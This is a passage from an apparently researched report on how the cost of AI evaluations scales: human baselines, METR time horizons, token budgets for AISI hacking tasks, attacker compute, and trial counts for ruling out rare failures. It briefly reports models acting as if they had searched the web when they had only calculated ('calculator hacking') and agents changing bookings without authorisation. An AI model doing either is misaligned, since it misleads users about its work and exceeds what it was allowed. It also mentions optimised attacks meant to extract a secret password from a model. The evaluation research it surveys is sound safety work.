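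Cotra suggests that very long tasks may not be hard in a different way from shorter ones. Several people can rarely share a one-hour debugging job, because each step depends on the one before, but a month-long software project usually splits into parts that different people can work on. In the extreme case, an agent that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size by dividing up the work and keeping good records. Testers would then learn little from tasks much longer than 80 hours, and the cost of building test tasks would level off.

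Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project into tasks precise enough for people without the wider context to do might take two months. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team needs. That would shorten the wait for a baseline, but the testers would still have to pay everyone on the team.

Testers can also replace timed attempts with estimates, as METR does for most of its long tasks. *BRIDGE* (2026) describes a more systematic method that infers a task's difficulty from how well various models do on it, then converts that difficulty into human time. Each additional unit of difficulty corresponds to about 2.26 times as much human time. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, 92.3% of the estimates were between half and twice the time people took to first solve the task.

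This could remove much of the cost of baselines for moderately difficult tasks, but it is less useful for the tasks that testers most need. If every model fails a task, testers learn only that it is too hard for those models, and they cannot tell whether it would take a person a week or a year. The conversion also has to hold for tasks much longer than those used to establish it.

### Costs that rise in steps

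In biology and cybersecurity, the next useful test after a saturated one may be of a different kind and can cost much more. Experts need some hours to write a biology quiz, but a developer can then give it to every new model for little more than the price of computing. Once models answer nearly all the questions correctly, the developer still does not know whether they can help a beginner do the work in a laboratory, and finding out requires a test with people in a laboratory.

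*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports such a trial. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with or without help from mid-2025 AI models. The help made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks.

A trial with 153 participants gives better evidence about practical help than a quiz score, but it can miss a moderate effect. If the two groups are equal in size and about half the participants succeed, a standard calculation shows that a trial this size would detect a difference of about 23 percentage points four times out of five. Detecting a difference half as large would take about 600 people. By the time the findings appeared in February 2026, the models in the trial were also more than half a year old. Researchers who want to repeat the trial with a newer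 model have to recruit new participants, because the original ones have learned the techniques and are no longer novices. Most of the cost of a quiz is in building it, and developers can spread that over many models, but they have to pay most of the cost of a trial again each time.

Security tests have a similar jump in cost. Testers can build tasks cheaply from published software flaws, but the flaws and their fixes may already be in a model's training data. Harder tests need unpublished flaws, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each, so twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million. These tasks also lose much of their value once the software's maintainers fix the flaws and publish the details, which can then enter the training data of later models.

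A single growth exponent describes such costs badly. Suppose a $20,000 quiz remains useful for several generations of models and then has to be replaced by a $2 million trial, while capability rises tenfold over the whole period. The exponent for that period is 2, but it was 0 for most of that time and may be 0 again until the trial stops being informative. A developer who extrapolated from the quiz years would have budgeted $20,000 for the $2 million trial.

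### How far the time horizon can be trusted

The baseline formula uses the measured time horizon without adjustment, but that measurement depends on whom the testers time and which tasks they choose. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results while treating the human times as uncertain, which widened the confidence intervals for the horizons by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which would change the $2 million in the earlier example to about $4.6 million or $0.9 million.

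The growth exponent is less sensitive to these errors, because it depends only on the ratios between horizons. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that the public data could not rule out. In that case, the long tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and horizons would be growing faster than the chart indicates.

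The choice of tasks has a larger effect. When METR revised its suite in January 2026, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR also found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, so tests of that ability could use much shorter tasks, which would cost less to baseline.

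Longer tasks may not be much harder for AI models, which is a problem for anyone paying for them. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyzes the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks. METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of that relationship from the data and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

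That flat stretch has little effect on estimates for the strongest models, where the two methods nearly agree. But the tasks available to Nguyen and Fithian took at most about 30 hours, and they see no reason to assume that the relationship continues unchanged beyond that. If there is another flat stretch above 30 hours, testers could pay ten times as much for baselines on tasks ten times as long and still have a nearly saturated test, because models would complete the longer tasks almost as often. If difficulty rises more steeply there, somewhat longer tasks would be enough. Testers can find out which is true only by building and timing some of the longer tasks.

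Another objection is that the horizons on METR's chart are much too long to describe real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared them with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their internal use of AI. For 1 September 2026, Naam put the frontier's 80% horizon at 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, implying internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. However, the 26.7 hours was reconstructed from a general index of benchmark scores, not measured by METR. When Naam compared estimates for the same models, the gaps fell to 33 and 41 times.

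Some gap is expected because METR's tasks are unusually tidy. METR rates them on sixteen kinds of messiness, such as unclear goals or missing context, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives an average of 3.2 out of 16, with no task above 8. Short, messy tasks might therefore be a much cheaper way to bring back the failures that testers need. With the earlier inputs, baselines for 50 tasks of 24 minutes each would cost $10,000, although experts would probably have to judge the results.

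Those failures would be the wrong evidence for many inability claims. A model that cannot finish an office task because it does not know the company's habits may succeed once someone explains them. A person trying to misuse the model can also supply missing context, and can choose the parts of the work that suit it. Naam's comparison is a good reason to doubt forecasts that AI will soon do whole jobs, but a developer can't use a 12-minute horizon on everyday work to show that its model can't help with a longer, well-specified attack.

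## How much computing an AI agent needs before a test shows what it can do

Longer tasks cost more to run as well as to build. An agent on a long task reads files, tries commands, notices mistakes and starts again, and every step uses tokens. Testers cap the tokens to keep the cost of each run predictable. When a run hits the cap before the task is finished, they cannot tell whether the model lacked the ability or only needed more tokens, so the failure is weak evidence that the model can't do the task.

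### The curve behind a score

Testers do not have to pick one limit in advance. They can set a high one and record when each success arrives. The success rate at a budget of t tokens is then

S(t) = attempts that succeeded within t tokens / all attempts

One long run therefore also gives a result for every smaller budget. In its review of capability metrics, METR (2026) cautions that this works only if the agent would have behaved the same way under the smaller budget. A person with a week plans differently from one with a day, and an agent that knows its budget might too. Nobody has established how large this effect is.

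METR calls the flat part of a curve the practical plateau. Kwa and colleagues set token limits high enough to reach it for the original time horizons. The plateau has become harder to find in hacking tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular, a company with private hacking tests, each gave models from November 2025 and earlier unusually large budgets, as AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt. Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one step of the agent's work. Both used software that condensed the earlier part of a run so that the agent could continue after its history had grown too long to read at once.

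All the models did better with more tokens, but the newer ones gained more and could benefit from 10 to 50 times the usual budget. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A tester who had stopped at 10 million would have recorded that the models couldn't do those tasks.

AISI found that success rose roughly with the logarithm of tokens, so each doubling of tokens added about the same number of percentage points. In its illustrative example, a model succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, which is 4.6 doublings at about 5.4 points each. If the pattern continued, the model would reach 50% after 3.7 more doublings, at about 650 million tokens. AISI had too few runs to estimate the success rates precisely, and it could not fully separate the models' contribution from that of the software around them.

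### Why a token limit cuts off long tasks first

AISI then compared individual tasks. It took 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own security tasks, found the fewest tokens that any observed model had used to solve each one, and plotted that number against the time a skilled person needs. AISI's *More compute, more capability* gives the result as a power law:

fewest tokens ∝ (human time)^a, with a between about 0.7 and 1.0

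An AI agent needs at least 5 to 10 times as many tokens for a task that takes a person ten times as long. If every task has the same token limit, the agent can therefore make a full attempt at short tasks but runs out of tokens on the longest ones. AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, called The Last Ones, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of AISI's six longest security tasks every time, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit.

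This pattern has large exceptions. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of those tasks, each rated at eight hours or more, on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens. AISI also offers a rule of thumb that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions and a week of work billions. This rule is too crude for setting a budget because it has token use rising much faster with task length than AISI's own fitted exponent implies. Even with an exponent of 1, a 40-hour task would need only 40 times as many tokens as a one-hour task.

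The exponent may also differ between subjects. In *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), a study of mathematical programming puzzles, GPT-5.4's tokens per correct answer rose in proportion to human solving time raised to the power 0.64. Human time accounted for about half of the variation. The fit excluded puzzles that the model solved less than half the time.

Computer scientists often measure a problem's difficulty by the number of steps an algorithm needs in the worst case, but this is a poor guide to how many tokens a model will use. *LLM Complexity* (2026) reports a test of five models on twelve kinds of problem, from sorting a list to the much harder job of finding numbers in it that add up to a given total. Token use was only weakly related to worst-case difficulty. The time a person needs for a task is an imperfect basis for a token limit, but it seems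 to be a better one.

The token limit strongly affects the measured time horizon. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the 80% horizon of the best models on its security tasks rose from about 2 hours to about 14. Among models released over the past year, the upward trend was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. A tester who keeps the limit fixed for consistency will therefore underestimate both the ability of the newest models and the speed of progress.

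The 14-hour horizon is the less certain of the two. The longest task in the suite took 12 hours when AISI published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, so unless AISI has since added longer tasks, the estimate extends beyond the tasks it is based on. The horizon also grew only sevenfold when the token budget was 20 times as large. If tokens had been the only obstacle, it should have grown at least 20-fold, so some of the remaining failures presumably had other causes.

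AISI uses a limit of 2.5 million tokens for its trend line, although it knows this is too low to show what the models can do. Without the limit, the models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. The limit makes the test usable again for comparing models, but a developer cannot cite failures under this limit as evidence that a model is unable to do a task.

### Where more computing helps

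In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) make the most systematic comparison across subjects. Most of them work at AISI and they reuse some of its security results, so their findings don't independently confirm the studies above. They ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. They then added existing results from two security benchmarks, which brought the total to 12 models.

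The researchers used three simple methods to get more out of each model: raising the token limits, condensing the history of long runs, and letting the model submit up to 999 answers per run. In half of the runs on the five main benchmarks, the model learned whether each answer was correct, and in the other half it learned only that its answer had been saved. A run counted as a success if any of its answers was right.

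| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (work on a command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
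| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Tokens still matter on the two software benchmarks, where the small gains came from less than doubling limits that were already high. Over a wider range, from 1 million to 10 million tokens, AISI reports gains of about 25% on the same two benchmarks. On HealthBench, the models hardly improved even with more than 600 times the usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying out an attack, and help little when feedback is weak or absent.

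The FrontierMath figure is uncertain. The sample had only twelve problems, so a gain of 11.7 points is between one and two problems per model, and the gain varied widely between models.

On Humanity's Last Exam, models gained 15.5 points with feedback on whether their answers were correct and 8.3 without it. Which condition is more realistic depends on the threat. A hacker finds out at once whether an attempt worked, so a hacking test without feedback would understate the danger. But someone designing a pathogen would have to wait for laboratory results, so a biology test that immediately marked each answer would give the model help that the attacker lacks.

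A flat curve can also result from how testers spend the tokens. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs that shared the same total budget. On HealthBench, where making runs longer had barely helped, using ten runs raised the share of cases with at least one good answer from 50% to 78%. On Humanity's Last Exam the share rose from 42% to 61%, but on the other three benchmarks it rose only 3 to 6 points. These gains are useful in practice only if someone can pick out the good answer from the ten, which an attacker without expertise might not be able to do.

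McFadyen and colleagues separated three kinds of improvement to find out why newer models do better. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two independent runs. Reliability is how often it solves those tasks, and efficiency is how few tokens it needs to solve them. Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks analyzed, were more reliable on five, and used significantly fewer tokens on four.

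Newer models improve mainly by solving harder tasks, which use more tokens, so a test that keeps an old token limit misses more of their ability. If they had mainly become more efficient, they would need fewer tokens for the same tasks, and the old limit would become more generous every year. On FrontierMath, the later models generally kept improving at budgets where the two oldest had levelled off.

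Readers of published scores often cannot tell whether the token limit was adequate. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources that report results on these benchmarks, including research papers, leaderboards and developers' announcements, and 42 did not state a token limit.

### How fast tokens per attempt grow

These exponents can be used to estimate how quickly testing must grow to measure the limit of a model's ability. METR's horizons now double roughly every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase per year. After a year, an attempt at a task as long as the horizon therefore needs about 5 times as many tokens if tokens rise with task length to the power 0.7, and 10 times as many if the power is 1. With the horizon as the measure of capability, computing per attempt grows as capability to a power between 0.7 and 1.

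The yearly increase depends heavily on the doubling time. AISI measured a doubling time of 4.7 months on its security tasks with the 2.5-million-token limit. If that trend were 60% steeper, as AISI found for recent models at 50 million tokens, the doubling time would be about 2.9 months.

| Doubling time of the horizon | Growth of the horizon per year | Growth of tokens per attempt per year |
|---|---|---|
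| 4.7 months | 6 times | 3.5 to 6 times |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 5 to 10 times |
| 2.9 months | 17 times | 7 to 17 times |

At the 50-million limit, AISI paid about $10 for an average run and less than $60 for the most expensive. Five attempts at each of the 71 security tasks that McFadyen and colleagues used would cost about $3,600. If the computing needed grows 5 to 10 times a year and token prices do not fall, the same number of attempts at tasks near the horizon would cost $18,000 to $36,000 after one year and $90,000 to $360,000 after two. Even $360,000 is well below the $2 million for human baselines in the earlier example, so computing is likely to remain the smaller expense for tests of this kind for some time.

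This estimate of yearly growth could be too high if each generation of models needs fewer tokens for the same task, because AISI's exponent only compares tasks of different lengths. It could also be too low for a tester who wants the model to succeed reliably, because the exponent describes the successful run that used the fewest tokens. A limit set at that minimum would cut off most other runs, so the limit has to be several times higher. The growth rate stays the same only if that multiple stays constant.

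As with human baselines, the growth exponent for a claim about a fixed threshold is close to 0, because a test of a 20-hour attack needs only a budget large enough for a 20-hour attack, even as models improve. It may not be exactly 0, because a better model can sometimes use tokens that an older one would have wasted on the same task, as happened on FrontierMath. Testers would then have to raise the token limit until the new model's score also levels off.

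### The attacker with $10 million

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, thinks current safety tests use far too little computing. In *RL for LLMs* (2026), lecture slides for a Stanford course, Brown wrote that developers typically run tests for catastrophic risks on budgets below $100, while a determined state could easily spend $10 million on running the model. A model's failure on a $100 budget shows little about what it would do for such an attacker. Brown wants developers to project how models would perform at higher budgets. The abstract of Brown's later conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, proposes changing companies' preparedness frameworks to account for realistic heavy use.

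In AISI's results, success rises logarithmically with spending, so a test with a small budget can greatly understate what a model can do with a larger one. At 5.4 percentage points per doubling of the budget, the rate in AISI's illustration, a model that succeeded 5% of the time with $100 would succeed about 94% of the time with $10 million, about 17 doublings later. But this calculation extends the pattern to 100,000 times the starting budget, and nobody has shown that it holds that far.

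There is good evidence that single runs level off. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave four agents up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 open-ended problems, such as making a program run faster, and tracked the best solution so far. They converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players, in which a lead of 400 points means winning ten times out of eleven. For comparison, they calculated how much an agent would gain by starting afresh many times and keeping the best result. With ten times as many fresh starts, an agent finds a better solution than it would with the original number ten times out of eleven, so this crude method gains exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens.

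Several of the agents beat that rate early in a run, when they could build on their own work, but in the combined results all of them fell below it as the runs went on. A state that simply let one agent run on $10 million of computing would probably waste much of the money.

An attacker could avoid some of that waste by splitting the token budget across several runs. On a puzzle about packing shapes, Liu and colleagues found that after about 38 million tokens, one agent was improving more slowly than it would from a fresh start. So they split 100 million tokens into three runs, which scored 264 Elo points higher than a single long run and 355 higher than ten short ones. By the Elo formula, the three runs would beat the long run about 82% of the time. In programming contests, the best human entrants kept improving for days after the agents had slowed down, so the agents had not run out of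 possible improvements. When a single long run levels off, testers have found only the limit of that way of using the model, and a better way might get further.

The token budget at which scores plateau also changes between generations of models. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) grouped models by the half-year of their release and compared their benchmark scores at different token budgets. Returns diminished in every period until scores plateaued, but the plateau generally came at larger budgets for later models. The one significant exception was a benchmark of reasoning over long texts. In AISI's simulated network attacks, performance was probably still improving at 100 million tokens. A token limit based on last year's model may therefore be too low for testing this year's.

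The low price of a run supports part of Brown's case. AISI's runs at 50 million tokens mostly cost far less than $100, and they revealed successes that a 10-million-token limit would have hidden. Developers can afford much higher token limits than they often use, at least on the hardest tasks. But they cannot match the $10 million directly, because five attempts at each of 20 tasks would cost $1 billion at $10 million per attempt. Time is another obstacle, since Brown points out that developers must run an agent for a month to be certain what it will do after that long.

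How much of the gap matters depends on which attackers the safety claim covers. If a developer claims that nobody can carry out an attack with less than $1,000 of computing, the same 100 attempts cost at most $100,000, which a large company can easily afford. That claim covers most criminals and amateurs, but not states. A state with $10 million can also hire human experts, so the developer would need to ask how much the model adds to what those experts could already do.

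Princeton CITP's *The “Bubble” of Risk* argues that adversaries with minimal resources can make hacking agents significantly more capable, and that assessments should allow for this. To represent an attacker with $1,000, testers would have to spend some of that money on improving the agent, not just on running it.

Irregular measures cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If the limit on computing per run is very low, almost every run fails and each success is expensive. If it is very high, the attacker pays for long runs that went wrong early. The cost per success is lowest at a limit somewhere in between, and an attacker who can recognise success would stop any run that hasn't succeeded by that point and start another. If the cost per success at that limit is $50,000, the model is expensive for a petty criminal but cheap for a state.

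The answer also changes as prices fall. Brown suggests that an ability that costs $1 million today might cost $100 next year, a 10,000-fold fall. Ruiloba Portilla found a slower fall, 73-fold a year, in the cost of running one group of benchmarks. Even at that rate, a 10,000-fold fall would take only a little over two years. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can repeat the test as prices fall and withdraw the model if the earlier conclusion no longer holds. A developer that has published the model's weights, the trained parameters that let anyone run it, cannot take them back, so its tests before release would need a budget that reflects what attackers will be able to afford years later.

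## Rare failures and the number of trials

A developer who claims that its safeguards hold, or that its model will not choose to do harm, is claiming that failures are rare. Testers can give every attempt enough tokens and still miss a failure that happens once in a million uses. A short calculation gives the number of attempts they need.

### What a test without failures proves

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each use, independently of its other uses. The probability of n uses in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Testers who want 95% confidence look for the failure rate that would produce such a clean record only 5% of the time:

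(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So np ≈ 3, which gives

upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3/n

trials needed to exclude a failure rate p ≈ 3/p

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Excluding a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and excluding 1 in a million takes about 3 million. Small tests prove very little. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 correctly rejected all 36 flawed cases in one set, yet the 95% interval for its miss rate still reached 10%. (The rule of three gives 8%. The published interval is wider because it leaves 2.5% at each end.)

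If one failure occurs during the test, testers need about 4.7/p trials, rather than 3/p, to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p. At a failure rate of p, that many trials would produce no more than one failure only about 5% of the time.

| Failures seen | Upper bound on the rate | Trials needed to exclude 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4.7 million |
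| 2 | 6.3/n | 6.3 million |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 7.8 million |

Testers should choose a row before they start. If they plan for 3 million trials, see one failure and extend the test to 4.7 million, they give an unsafe model two chances to pass. The risk of wrongly clearing a model that fails exactly once in a million uses rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

The shortest test, which requires 3/p trials without a failure, also rejects many models that meet the limit. A model whose true failure rate is half the limit has only a 22% chance of passing, and one whose rate is a tenth of the limit still fails about a quarter of the time. A developer who doesn't want to reject good models has to allow some failures, and therefore run more trials.

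Estimating a small failure rate takes more trials than showing that it is below a given limit. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) calculates that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about 10% takes 10 million samples, whereas the rule of three needs 300,000 to show that the rate is no higher than that. Comparing models that all look nearly perfect requires the more precise estimate. The same paper found that failure rates still differed by up to 2.4 times among models with more than 99.9% accuracy. METR describes reliability on this scale by its number of nines, where 99.9% is three nines, and each extra nine requires ten times as many trials.

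### Uses, harm and the tolerated rate

Nothing in the rule of three refers to capability. A chess program and a superhuman hacker need the same 3 million trials if both must fail less than once in a million uses. Capability matters because it changes the tolerated failure rate, which is the rate that testers have to exclude. Putting the earlier formula for that rate in place of p gives

n ≈ 3 × uses per year × harm per failure / tolerated harm per year

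If the tolerated harm stays fixed, the number of trials needed grows in proportion to the number of uses multiplied by the average harm per failure. Suppose a developer tolerates $1 million of harm a year from a model with 100 million uses, and a failure costs $1,000 on average. The tolerated failure rate is then 1 in 100,000 uses, and the test takes 300,000 trials. If the next model has five times as many uses, and each failure does four times as much damage because people trust the model with larger jobs, the test takes 6 million trials.

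The formula requires the largest tests for the worst harms. The number of failures a developer can accept each year is the tolerated harm divided by the harm per failure. If that number is 1,000, the test needs only a small fraction of a year's uses. If it is one, the test needs three years' worth of uses, and if the developer can accept only one failure in ten years, it needs thirty years' worth. No developer can run a test that large before releasing a product with billions of uses.

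Average harm can also be misleading. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the harm from agents as heavy-tailed, meaning that most failures are benign but some are catastrophic. The $1,000 average in the example could come from one failure in 100,000 that costs $100 million, while the others cost nothing. Testers who examined 100 failures would almost certainly see only harmless ones and estimate the average harm as near zero. A developer is therefore safer setting a separate, much lower limit on the rate of catastrophic failures than relying on one average.

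How fast n grows with capability depends on how the number of uses and the harm per failure grow. If both doubled whenever capability doubled, n would grow with an exponent of 2, on top of the growth exponent b. But use also depends on many other things, including price, and a developer can limit the harm per failure, for example by having a person approve the model's work before it takes effect. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue on these grounds that reliability requirements should rise with an agent's autonomy. An agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when nobody checks its work.

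### Whether better models fail less often

The number of trials, n, depends on the failure rate that testers must rule out, not on the model's actual rate. A model that fails less often therefore needs just as many trials, but it is more likely to pass. If failures per use fell as fast as the product of uses and harm per failure rose, total harm would stay level.

The evidence that this happens is mixed. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each one five times on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. The models' overall reliability score rose only slightly over that period, with moderate gains on the customer-service tasks and hardly any on the assistant tasks.

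However, that score is not a failure rate. One component, consistency, equals (2s − 1)² for each task, where s is the share of runs that succeed. A model that succeeds on 80% of its runs gets the same 0.36 as one that succeeds on 20%, even though it fails far less often.

The results on broken rules are more relevant to safety, and more encouraging. The newest models were much less likely to charge a customer the wrong amount or change a booking without authorisation, and most of the remaining violations were of low or moderate severity. But five runs on each of 26 tasks make only 130 runs, so even if none had broken a rule, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 2.3%.

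OpenAI has measured much lower rates in real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations. The rates of nine changed by less than a factor of 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. New kinds can also appear. GPT-5.1 introduced "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched the web. GPT-5.4 did this about 35 times per 100,000 conversations. So a developer can't assume that a newer model's failures will become rarer as fast as its popularity grows.

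### Limits from aircraft and cars

Engineers met this problem decades ago with software that controls aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that limit, it would run for 10 billion hours between failures on average, so testers with one copy would expect to wait about 1.14 million years to see the first. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still expect to wait about 114 years.

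Testing still takes too long when programmers fix faults as they find them. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from a program whose failure rate fell from 98% per input to under 0.1% as its programmers removed six bugs. By their estimate, meeting the target would require removing 23 bugs, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) why finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns. Frequent faults show up first, so later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. In their data from a command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the average time between failures rose less than fourfold. Each fix may also introduce a new fault, and testers can rule that out only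 by running the repaired program for a long time without a failure. A developer who retrains a model after a failed test has the same problem, because the earlier clean trials came from a different model.

They did not consider the targets excessive. Airliners are usually required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours, and a fleet of 1,000 aircraft in service for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure at that rate. They concluded that nobody could validate such low failure rates in complex software.

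Road safety is a less extreme case. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) starts from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show they were no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to do this. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

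Language models are easier to test in one respect, because a developer can run thousands of conversations at once, while a car has to drive its miles in real time. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system receiving one input a day, each testable in a tenth of a second, would take only 1.3 years to test to the aircraft standard. They thought few real-time systems fit that description, but a chatbot nearly does.

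Money therefore limits AI testing more often than time does. At a hypothetical cent per short conversation, 3 million trials cost $30,000. At $10 each, the average AISI paid for its long security runs, they cost $30 million. Excluding a failure rate of one in a billion would take 3 billion trials, which would cost $30 billion at the same price. Each result also needs grading. If an automated grader misses a fifth of all failures at random, testers need 25% more trials to compensate, but extra trials can't make up for a grader that misses every failure of one kind.

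### When trials count for less

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and that the test inputs resemble real use. Repeated runs of one task are often not independent, as GPT-5's all-or-nothing results on many of METR's tasks showed, so testers usually learn more from a new prompt than from repeating an old one. Suppose testers give a model 100 prompts, 30 times each, and see no failures. If the prompt entirely determines the result, they have 100 trials instead of 3,000, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 3% instead of 0.1%. If the correlation between runs of the same prompt is 0.5, the usual correction leaves the equivalent of about 194 independent trials and a bound of about 1.5%.

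The second assumption is harder to meet because reliability depends on what people ask. A failure rate measured on schoolwork, for example, is a poor guide to the failure rate on legal advice. Littlewood and Strigini noted that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one environment to another. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) makes the same point about AI in its title.

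To test models under conditions closer to real use, Williams and colleagues took conversations that users had held with an earlier ChatGPT model, removed the last response and had the new model write it instead. An automated grader then counted misbehaviour. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Their predicted rates of misbehaviour differed from the rates after release by an average factor of 1.75, compared with 2.44 when they used WildChat, an older public collection of chats.

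The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on calculator hacking. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 21 times higher. The main cause appears to have been a mismatch between the test environment and the live product, so a larger sample would have made the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

Even a perfect simulation has too few conversations to reliably show the rarest failures. A catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Old conversations also cannot reveal failures that depend on a new tool. Other failures depend on scale and cannot be found by testing one conversation at a time. For example, if thousands of agents react to the same market news by making the same trade, each trade might look harmless in a test, even though together they cause a crash.

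### Forecasting from the riskiest inputs

Some methods use near misses to estimate a failure rate without waiting for a failure. A model's responses are partly random, so a question it usually refuses may get a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this chance the question's elicitation probability. Testers can estimate it by asking the same question many times, or calculate the probability of one particular harmful answer directly from the model's outputs.

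To make the forecast, the testers first convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the small values. They then plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare each one is, fit a straight line, and extend it to the number of questions expected in real use. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other record events, gives reasons to expect a straight line for many kinds of data.

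In an invented test of 1,000 questions, the riskiest 1 in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, so the exponent halves as the rarity rises tenfold. If the line holds, the exponent will keep halving with each tenfold rise. The riskiest question in 10,000 will then have a probability of 10⁻², and the riskiest in 100,000 will produce a harmful answer about one time in ten, even though the test itself probably produced none.

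Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models from 2024, with questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk of the riskiest question among 90,000, they were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all settings, their forecasts of the highest risk were that close 72% of the time. They underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores underestimated it in 72%. Their largest deployments were a thousand times the size of the test, and the test and deployment questions always came from the same source. A company that tests 100,000 questions and then serves 10 billion would have to extrapolate a hundred times further than they did.

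A later paper, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), applied the forecast to real WildChat prompts marked as toxic and measured the chance that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. In one example, chosen because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

They identify two causes. The highest scores may curve upwards instead of following a straight line, or the test may lack a rare kind of input that occurs in real use. In an experiment where a model had to keep a password secret, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of prompts. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts usually contained at least one. Fitting the line more carefully to ordinary prompts would not have revealed how the model responds to the attacks.

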